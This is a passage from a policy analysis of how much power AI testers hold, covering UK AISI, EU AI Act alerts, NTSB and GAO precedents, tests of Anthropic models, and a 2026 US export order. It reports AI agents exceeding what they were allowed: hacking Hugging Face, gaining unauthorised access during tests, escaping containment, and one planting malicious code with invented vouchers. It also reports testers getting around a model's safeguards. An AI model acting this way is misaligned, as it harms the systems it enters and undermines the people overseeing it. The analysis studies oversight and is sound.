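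The White House objected in September even though UK AISI's findings bind nobody. Its stated concern was who would handle a powerful new model first. An international panel that summarises published research does not raise that concern, so the argument for keeping assessors without power may suit panels better than testers. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will provide another test. Narayan wants UK AISI to help shape a shared understanding of technical standards, while the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). If Washington accepted the standards but rejected the rules, that would support the case for advice that binds nobody.

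### Influence before a decision

Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, argued that officials seldom base a decision on a single study. More often, ideas from many studies reach them through colleagues, advisers and journalists and gradually change how they see a problem, and few can name the research that changed their minds. Weiss called this process enlightenment, and through it an assessor without power could influence how officials think for years before any decision changed.

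British policy on critical infrastructure, such as power and water, may be an example. In March 2026, a parliamentarian asked how UK AISI received systematic information about AI incidents in these sectors. Narayan's answer did not name a mechanism. In May, the MP Oliver Dowden asked whether the government would change its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because new models had become so good at finding software flaws. Narayan said he would keep the matter under review. According to Butcher, by October Narayan was preparing amendments that would tighten infrastructure companies' duty to report AI-related security breaches.

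UK AISI had been testing models' cyber abilities and sharing its findings with government departments, so it may have helped ministers see the problem. But the heads of Britain's intelligence agencies had reportedly warned ministers about AI attacks too, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Any of these could have prompted the amendments.

Weiss also described a less admirable use of research, in which officials under pressure to act reply that studies are already under way. Narayan does something similar when asked about compulsory testing, answering with a list of the institute's tests. A minister who sincerely believed in voluntary testing might give the same answers, but none of Narayan's answers names a finding that would lead the government to legislate.

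## Obliging decision-makers to answer

No British law obliges ministers to respond to assessors' findings, so Narayan could answer questions about compulsory testing without discussing any. Under a third view of assessors' powers, ministers and regulators would still make the decisions, as the British government wants, but someone with the power to act would be legally required to consider each finding and reply.

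A duty to respond requires a decision-maker to answer a finding, but not to agree with it. Its strength depends on its terms. A minister who must reply by a fixed date and publish reasons for refusing has more to lose by ignoring a warning than one who need only acknowledge it. Parliament already has a mild version of this duty. By convention, the British government replies to select committee reports within two months, but no such convention covers UK AISI's test results.

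A duty to answer is attractive because it gives the assessor influence without a veto, and a veto might deter companies from sharing their models. But a formal answer is only the third of the five steps of uptake, and a decision-maker determined to do nothing can satisfy the duty with a well-written refusal.

### The EU's qualified alert

A few AI rules already attach consequences to findings. Companies set risk thresholds for their own models but can rewrite them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents but does not require the state to answer each report. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving outside experts a formal way to start the enforcement process.

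The experts sit on a scientific panel that the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission, it has 60 members, most of them academics. They serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider. The panel has no power over companies, but under Article 90 of the AI Act it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

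The panel can send an alert before an accident happens. For example, it could in principle send one about the flaw in the chemical-weapon case before anybody exploited it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member may start preparing an alert, but a majority, 31 of the 60, must vote to send it. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

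The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This looks deliberate, or at least like an odd oversight, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information. It also does not expressly require anyone to publish an alert or the decision to close it, although the panel's opinions and recommendations are normally public.

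The Act's preamble is more forceful about alerts, which "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (*Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). But a recital only helps courts interpret a law, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The AI Office therefore has to decide quickly but does not have to justify its decision.

### From an alert to a fine

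After an alert, the Commission can ask for information, test the model, request changes and impose fines. In the table, "the Commission" includes the AI Office. The AI Board consists of member state representatives.

| Step | Who may start it | What the Commission must do | What it may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Decide within two weeks, and inform the AI Board before acting | Any further action |
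| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the panel's request | State the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines | The panel's request, with reasons |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office | Consult the AI Board first | An evaluation, even after an alert |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission | Complete an evaluation before requesting new safeguards against a systemic risk | Any measure |
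| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Let the company comment on preliminary findings | Any fine |

The panel needs fewer votes to ask for information than to send an alert. A third of its members (20 of 60) can authorise the member leading a task to ask the Commission to question a company. That member must show that the panel could not do the task otherwise. If the Commission agrees, the company has to answer. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

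The AI Office can order an evaluation of a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular following a qualified alert". The European Commission may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation, so an expert who voted for an alert could later test the model.

Article 93 sets a higher threshold for new safeguards than for withdrawing a model from the market. New safeguards must follow an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, while a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". If a company offers to fix the problem while it is talking to the AI Office, the European Commission may make the offer legally binding and end the matter there. When measures follow an alert, three panel members advise the Commission on them.

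The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, answering a request for information badly or not at all, refusing access for an evaluation, and failing to carry out a requested measure. The guide also says that national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and that companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

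The procedure puts more pressure on developers than on the Commission, which can stop after any step. Once the Commission has closed an alert, the panel has no right of appeal under the regulation.

### The alert system by December 2026

All these powers were in force by December 2026. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

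The Commission first used the powers in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, the access they give outside evaluators and how they consider outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The last question comes close to obliging companies to respond to such recommendations, because a developer that had ignored a tester's advice would have to explain why to a regulator.

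In October, the Commission turned to the Hugging Face hack and to a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

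By then, the public record showed no qualified alert, completed evaluation, measure or fine. The panel had influenced the process informally. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the requests for information, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

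The panel probably did not cause the inquiry. The hacks had made headlines for months, and the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) says the Commission demanded information on the day of the special meeting. The panel may have improved the questions, but the Commission has not said which ones came from panel members. Contributing questions was easier than sending an alert because it needed no majority vote. It also meant the AI Office could drop a question without telling anyone.

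An alert might not have helped, because the Act exempts research and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have no power to act on a warning from the panel about a model that a company was still testing.

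The AI Office's capacity is also limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

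### The National Transportation Safety Board

In transport, the United States has had a stricter duty to respond for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other serious accidents. It recommends ways to prevent similar accidents but cannot ground aircraft or write rules. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975, partly because its investigators sometimes have to criticise that department.

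When the board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board makes the reply public. The EU's two-week deadline is much shorter, but the AI Office can close an alert without giving the kind of public reasons the Secretary must give.

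The duty covers the department's own agencies, including the FAA. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments also receive recommendations, but this law does not oblige them to answer. An AI law with the same scope would require an answer from the regulator but not from the developer, who could fix the model soonest.

The board can take possession of wreckage and compel witnesses and documents, so, unlike UK AISI, it does not depend on a company's goodwill. Federal law also bars the board's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions. The American model therefore separates the power to investigate from the power to punish, a distinction often missing from arguments about AI testers.

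### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, relies more on repeated follow-up. An agency that receives a GAO recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it has done or plans to do. GAO then keeps the recommendation open in a public database and checks for evidence of progress, often for years. It also writes to the heads of major departments about the open recommendations it considers most important.

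The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cannot make an agency follow its recommendations, but it reports to Congress, which sets the agency's budget. An AI assessor that reported to a legislature could easily adopt GAO's system for tracking whether recommendations are carried out. The pressure would be weaker on a private developer, whose money does not come from Congress.

### What acceptance rates leave out

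Both bodies have strong records by their own measures. The NTSB has reported for years that recipients adopt around 80% of its recommendations. GAO found in fiscal 2024 that agencies had implemented 70% of the recommendations it made four years earlier, below its target of 80% and the roughly 75% it had reported in the preceding years.

The two figures measure different things. The NTSB's staff judge whether a response is acceptable, and they can accept an alternative that achieves the same purpose. GAO takes all the recommendations from a single year and counts how many agencies have carried out four years later, because in its experience agencies seldom carry out older ones. GAO's rate therefore counts recommendations still open after four years as not carried out. A rate based only on closed cases leaves open recommendations out, which can make the assessor look more effective than it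 is. If a board has issued 100 recommendations and closed 50, 40 of them with acceptable action, its acceptance rate on closed cases is 80%, but recipients have acted acceptably on only 40% of all its recommendations.

An assessor may also achieve a high acceptance rate by making timid recommendations. Suppose it has nine cheap proposals, each certain to be accepted and expected to save one life a year, and an expensive one that would save 50 lives a year but has a 20% chance of acceptance. If it leaves out the expensive proposal, it can expect a perfect acceptance rate and nine lives saved a year. Including the proposal lowers the expected acceptance rate to 92% but raises the expected number of lives saved to 19. If funders judged the assessor by its acceptance rate, it would have reason to leave out the proposal with the largest expected benefit.

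Decision-makers can take decades to accept a recommendation. After two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic systems that stop a train when the driver makes a mistake. It repeated the call after many later accidents. Congress required the technology on major lines in October 2008, about a month after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. A rail safety bill was already moving through Congress before Chatsworth, so the crash was not the only cause of the law. But a duty to respond to the NTSB's recommendations had been in place for more than 30 years and had not been enough to bring the law about.

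Neither rate shows what would have happened without the recommendation. After a crash, an airline may already be rewriting its procedures when the board recommends the change, and the board can still count it as a success.

### Warning before any harm

A minister can more easily defend rejecting advice from an AI assessor than from an accident board. The board starts from an undisputed event, such as a plane crash, and a minister who rejects its advice risks blame for the next one. An AI assessor often has only a test result and an argument about what somebody might do with the model, so a minister who rejects its forecast may never face any evidence that the forecast was right.

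Even in aviation, warning signs can go unused until people die. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that records already available to the government showed more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA temporarily restricted the helicopter route after the crash. In March, the NTSB urged it to make the change permanent by keeping helicopters off part of the route whenever certain runways were in use, and the Transportation Secretary agreed the same day.

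GAO is a better precedent for early warnings, since many of its reports concern losses that have not happened yet. But its auditors usually examine programmes whose rules and spending they can document, while AI testers have to predict how people will misuse a system that is only weeks old.

AI has now had accidents of its own, and they suit the NTSB's model better. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the UN's panel published a study of it. The study found that OpenAI's agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes one member, the engineer Qinghua Lu, who recommended learning from incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation but warned that these practices "may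 not be enough" for more capable agents that are harder to monitor. Unlike the NTSB, the UN panel also cannot compel evidence and has no right to an answer.

Timing is the hardest thing to transfer. In the chemical-weapon case, the company plans to release its model in a week, so the NTSB's 90-day deadline would be useless. The AI Office has two weeks to respond to an alert. Even if 31 experts voted for the alert on the day of the test, the office could reply a week after the model went on sale.

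Lawmakers could solve this by making the company wait for the regulator's answer. But at $500 million a month, a two-week wait would cost the company in the earlier example about $230 million. An assessor whose finding could impose that cost would hold a temporary veto, and the company would again have a reason to keep the assessor out or dispute its evidence.

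## British tests of Claude models and what followed

UK AISI reported on two Anthropic launches in the first half of 2026 but had no power over either. It published its results on Claude Mythos Preview in April, after which Britain's financial authorities told banks to strengthen their defences. In June, its testers found ways around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic released the model before they had finished their work.

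### The April tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it with only about 40 companies, so they could start repairing their systems. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

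The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published its own results on 13 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness that the testers planted in a system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

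The second kind of test is closer to a real attack. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and, by its estimate, would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, puts the cost of an attack on that scale with Mythos Preview at roughly $5,000 to $10,000.

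The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it access, and could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, where it got stuck in the office part of the network.

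These results turned out to understate Mythos Preview's abilities. By June, the institute was reporting that the model succeeded in six in ten attempts on the company network and three in ten on the industrial one. It had predicted in April that a bigger token budget would raise the scores.

The institute ended by advising organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, but a bank could have ignored all of this advice without breaking any rule.

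### What the financial authorities told banks

Banks have more reason to listen to their supervisors. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They wrote that the models' cyber abilities already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, fix more flaws faster, check their suppliers and open-source software, and be ready to recover quickly from an attack. They also said that spending plans should account for systems that suppliers no longer support.

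The authorities noted that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless saw a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules (Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026)). The supervisors can penalise firms that break those rules. After 15 May, a bank that left serious flaws unfixed for months would have struggled to argue that it had not been warned.

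Much of the practical work went through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England runs jointly with the trade body UK Finance. Its members include the Treasury, the FCA, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and eight of the country's biggest banks. The group met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and declared the industry "prepared", as Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported. CMORG issued guidance to firms in June.

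In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), told the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee that the Bank expected its cyber stress tests to put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether the most important systems needed a backup that could provide a minimum service after an attack. Bailey said that information about individual firms' defences had to stay confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether banks are repairing flaws any faster than before.

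### Anthropic's announcement as a rival cause

Officials had started work on this response before UK AISI published its evaluation, so the publication did not prompt it. Reuters' *UK regulators rush to assess risks of latest Anthropic AI model* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on 12 April that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were already holding urgent talks with the NCSC and major banks. UK AISI published its evaluation the next day, a month before the joint statement. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that other countries had also acted.

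| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets banks to discuss the model | Insurance Journal |
| 12 April | The press reports urgent talks between British authorities and banks | Reuters |
| 13 April | UK AISI publishes its evaluation of Mythos Preview | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 22 April | CMORG meets and declares the industry "prepared" | Bloomberg |
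| 30 April | UK AISI publishes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| 15 May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issue their joint statement | FCA |
| June | CMORG issues guidance on frontier AI | Bailey |
| 9 July | The governor writes to the Treasury Committee | Bailey |

Anthropic's announcement is more likely to have triggered the talks. They concerned weaknesses that the company's model had exposed, and the American and Canadian authorities summoned their banks within days, without waiting for a British test. Bailey later wrote that the Bank had focused on the subject "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model". The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* describes finance officials meeting in Washington that month and reacting to the company's own claims. Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial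 Stability Board, the group of global regulators that he chairs, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

The publication dates do not settle whether UK AISI prompted the talks, because it had the model early and could have briefed officials in private, as Narayan says it does with national security agencies. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes him as saying of the Mythos tests, "We've taken action based on our findings," but gives no example of the action. A private warning to the Bank before 12 April would strengthen the institute's claim, but none of the authorities has mentioned one.

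The joint statement also contains nothing that could only have come from UK AISI. It lists the NCSC and CMORG as sources of guidance, but not the institute. Its advice about repairs and access controls resembles the institute's, but any security agency would have given the same advice.

The evidence of influence is stronger for later events. UK AISI took part in CMORG's discussions in May. In his July letter, Bailey cited its evaluation of GPT-5.5 to show that Mythos was no longer the only model with such abilities. Like the institute, he cautioned that success in a simulation does not prove that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. The GPT-5.5 result may also help to explain why the authorities moved from "prepared" in April to a list of things firms should be doing in May, since a second company now had a comparable model. But OpenAI's launch was also public, and participants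 in the April meeting had already agreed that firms needed to keep working on their defences.

UK AISI could also check Anthropic's claims from outside, which the company could not do itself. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model. One senior bank executive, who had not been able to test the model, told the Financial Times, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious." European regulators complained that they had no way of checking the claims. The institute's results gave British officials grounds to take the announcement seriously without exaggerating it. The results probably improved the officials' judgement, but it is hard to identify a decision that would have gone differently without them.

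### What a peer told the Lords about Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, with the safeguards on hacking and biology lifted, to a few vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that block dangerous requests or pass them to an older model. UK AISI found the underlying model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If Fable 5's filters failed, anyone could use the abilities that had worried bank supervisors in April.

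In the Lords debate of 16 June, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of "Fable 5 and Mythos" before the launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer added that Anthropic had released the model "regardless".

The AI Security Institute has published little that could confirm this. By late October, its *Updates on AISI's work* listed no separate report on Fable 5's safeguards. The institute's public account is a statement it gave to Anthropic, which printed it in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long document about the model's abilities and risks.

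That statement supports the first part of the claim. Within a few hours, the testers found a way to make Fable 5 answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete a long one, and they were still trying when Anthropic released the model. Charlie Maynard raised these interim results with Narayan in July.

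The part about dangerous substances has no support there, because the testers' statement about the safeguards concerns only hacking. Anthropic did add protections against chemical and biological weapons, because it decided to treat the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known weapons of these kinds. But this was the company's judgement of what the model could do without safeguards, and UK AISI had not reported a way around them. The peer may have confused that judgement with the testers' statement, or may have known of unpublished results. The reference to Mythos is also doubtful, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted that version's safeguards on hacking.

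The word "regardless" is fair in one sense, because Anthropic knew what the testers had found and published their findings on the day of the launch. But the statement contains no request to wait.

Anthropic also had more reassuring evidence. Outsiders it had invited to attack similar filters on an older model made about 100,000 attempts. They found two methods that each worked on a single task, but none that worked on hacking tasks in general. Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of its test tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known methods on Fable 5, and none worked. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

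UK AISI's results should have lowered that confidence. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but the institute's testers had partial success within hours. They cautioned that the time they took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models, but they were adapting their method and thought it might soon work on complete tasks. Anthropic launched without waiting to find out whether it would, though a short delay might have been enough to tell.

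### The minister's reply

The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" and asked for a law to let the institute delay such launches. According to the UK Parliament record, the minister pointed to sector regulators and said the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies. The minister also said that basic precautions would blunt much of what the new models could do.

The minister did not correct the remark about dangerous substances or say whether Anthropic should have waited. Later in the debate, another peer asked whether the government had checked that the company was fixing the flaw. The minister talked about the institute's good relations with developers and said that it publishes its findings so that people can address the risks, although the public had learned of these findings from the developer.

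By then, a US order had taken both models offline, so the flaw was no longer an immediate danger to the public. Anthropic disputed the order. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company accepted that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards but said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts. The British government kept to its position. In a Lords debate on AI legislation a month later, published by the UK Parliament, the minister promised a bill on "regulation for growth" and again praised the institute.

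### Power over banks but not over the release

The same institute tested models from the same company two months apart, so changes in the institute's expertise or reputation cannot explain much of the difference in what followed. The two cases required different people to act. In April, the danger was that criminals would use such models against banks. The Bank of England and the FCA already had power over banks and could respond within weeks under existing rules. In June, the problem was the release itself, and only people at Anthropic could act on the findings before the launch.

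The minister's reply fits this explanation. When asked about stopping a developer, the minister described advice to the developer's potential victims, which the government could provide. Such advice may help a well-run bank, but it does less for a small business with old software and no security staff, and no supervisor checks whether that business has followed it.

The difference probably also arose partly because the joint statement was easy to issue. It restated existing rules and required no confrontation with an AI company. Delaying Fable 5 would have hurt Anthropic, which officials hoped to persuade to expand in Britain, as City AM reported. Even if ministers had had the power to block the launch, they might not have used it, especially on interim results. Nobody had needed such a power in April, because Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos Preview.

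Anthropic had acted on the institute's findings before. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company said in September 2025 that it had given British government researchers early versions of its systems and internal security information, and had used their findings when changing its defences. In June it promised to keep working with UK AISI on Fable 5's safeguards. If it closed the gaps the testers had found, their work had an effect, but only after the launch and because the company chose to act.

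### The committee that could not get a meeting

MPs would need to know what the institute does, and how well it does it, before giving anyone in Britain power over releases. The Business and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan about the tests in July, asked that month to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work.

The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months. When it did reply, it offered a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. On 7 September, the committee's chair, Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

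Weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its own cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. But an MP deciding whether the institute should have a veto over other people's models would reasonably want to know how it ran these tests.

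The date was badly chosen, but the institute had not refused to give evidence, and dealing with the incident may have overstretched it. Commons committees can also summon witnesses, though Byrne did not invoke that power in his letter. Still, the committee had wanted the evidence to finish its inquiry, and this time the assessor caused the delay.

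## The US export order of June 2026 and the testers behind it

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export order forced the company to switch it off. UK AISI had found partial ways around the model's safeguards before the launch, but it had no power to delay the release. It is hard to establish what part CAISI, the American testing body, played in the decision. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its assessors appear to have had real power behind them, but administration officials had reportedly just told it to stop publishing its results.

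### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early testing. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, which protects civilian networks. The process had to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible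 Time*.

The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, so the most important judgement about a model rests with an intelligence agency that does most of its work in secret. The order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is only one of several offices that the lead agencies must consult. Yet NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

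On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo relayed that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

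### Amazon's warning

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to do things its safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Several outlets identified Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the person who raised the alarm. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

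The two sides describe 12 June differently. Politico reported in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

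Accounts also differ on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the researchers had asked the model only for what ordinary defenders ask for. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same danger because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

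Anthropic measured what Amazon's method had produced and found that a weaker model could do all of it, whereas the official was talking about what Fable 5 could do if somebody found a broader way past its safeguards. UK AISI's unfinished work gave that worry some support, since its testers had made progress towards such a method. But that kind of risk already existed on 9 June, so it does not explain why officials waited until Amazon called.

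### A private letter about foreign nationals

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter. Export law lets his department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule would normally need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never written one this broad.

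Bloomberg saw a copy of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Its report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he forbade the company to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The ban therefore covered a German customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston on a temporary visa, and many of Anthropic's engineers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order allowed no time to build one. Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone,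 including Americans, and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not release it. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, though the ban applies to foreigners from every country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build tools for cyberattacks. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which it would hardly have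 needed to do if the law already applied. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

Ten days before the letter, the president had issued an executive order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Lutnick relied on a different law, so he did not formally contradict the order. But developers learned that they could need a licence even though the testing framework was voluntary.

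The government reversed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

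### What CAISI tested, and when

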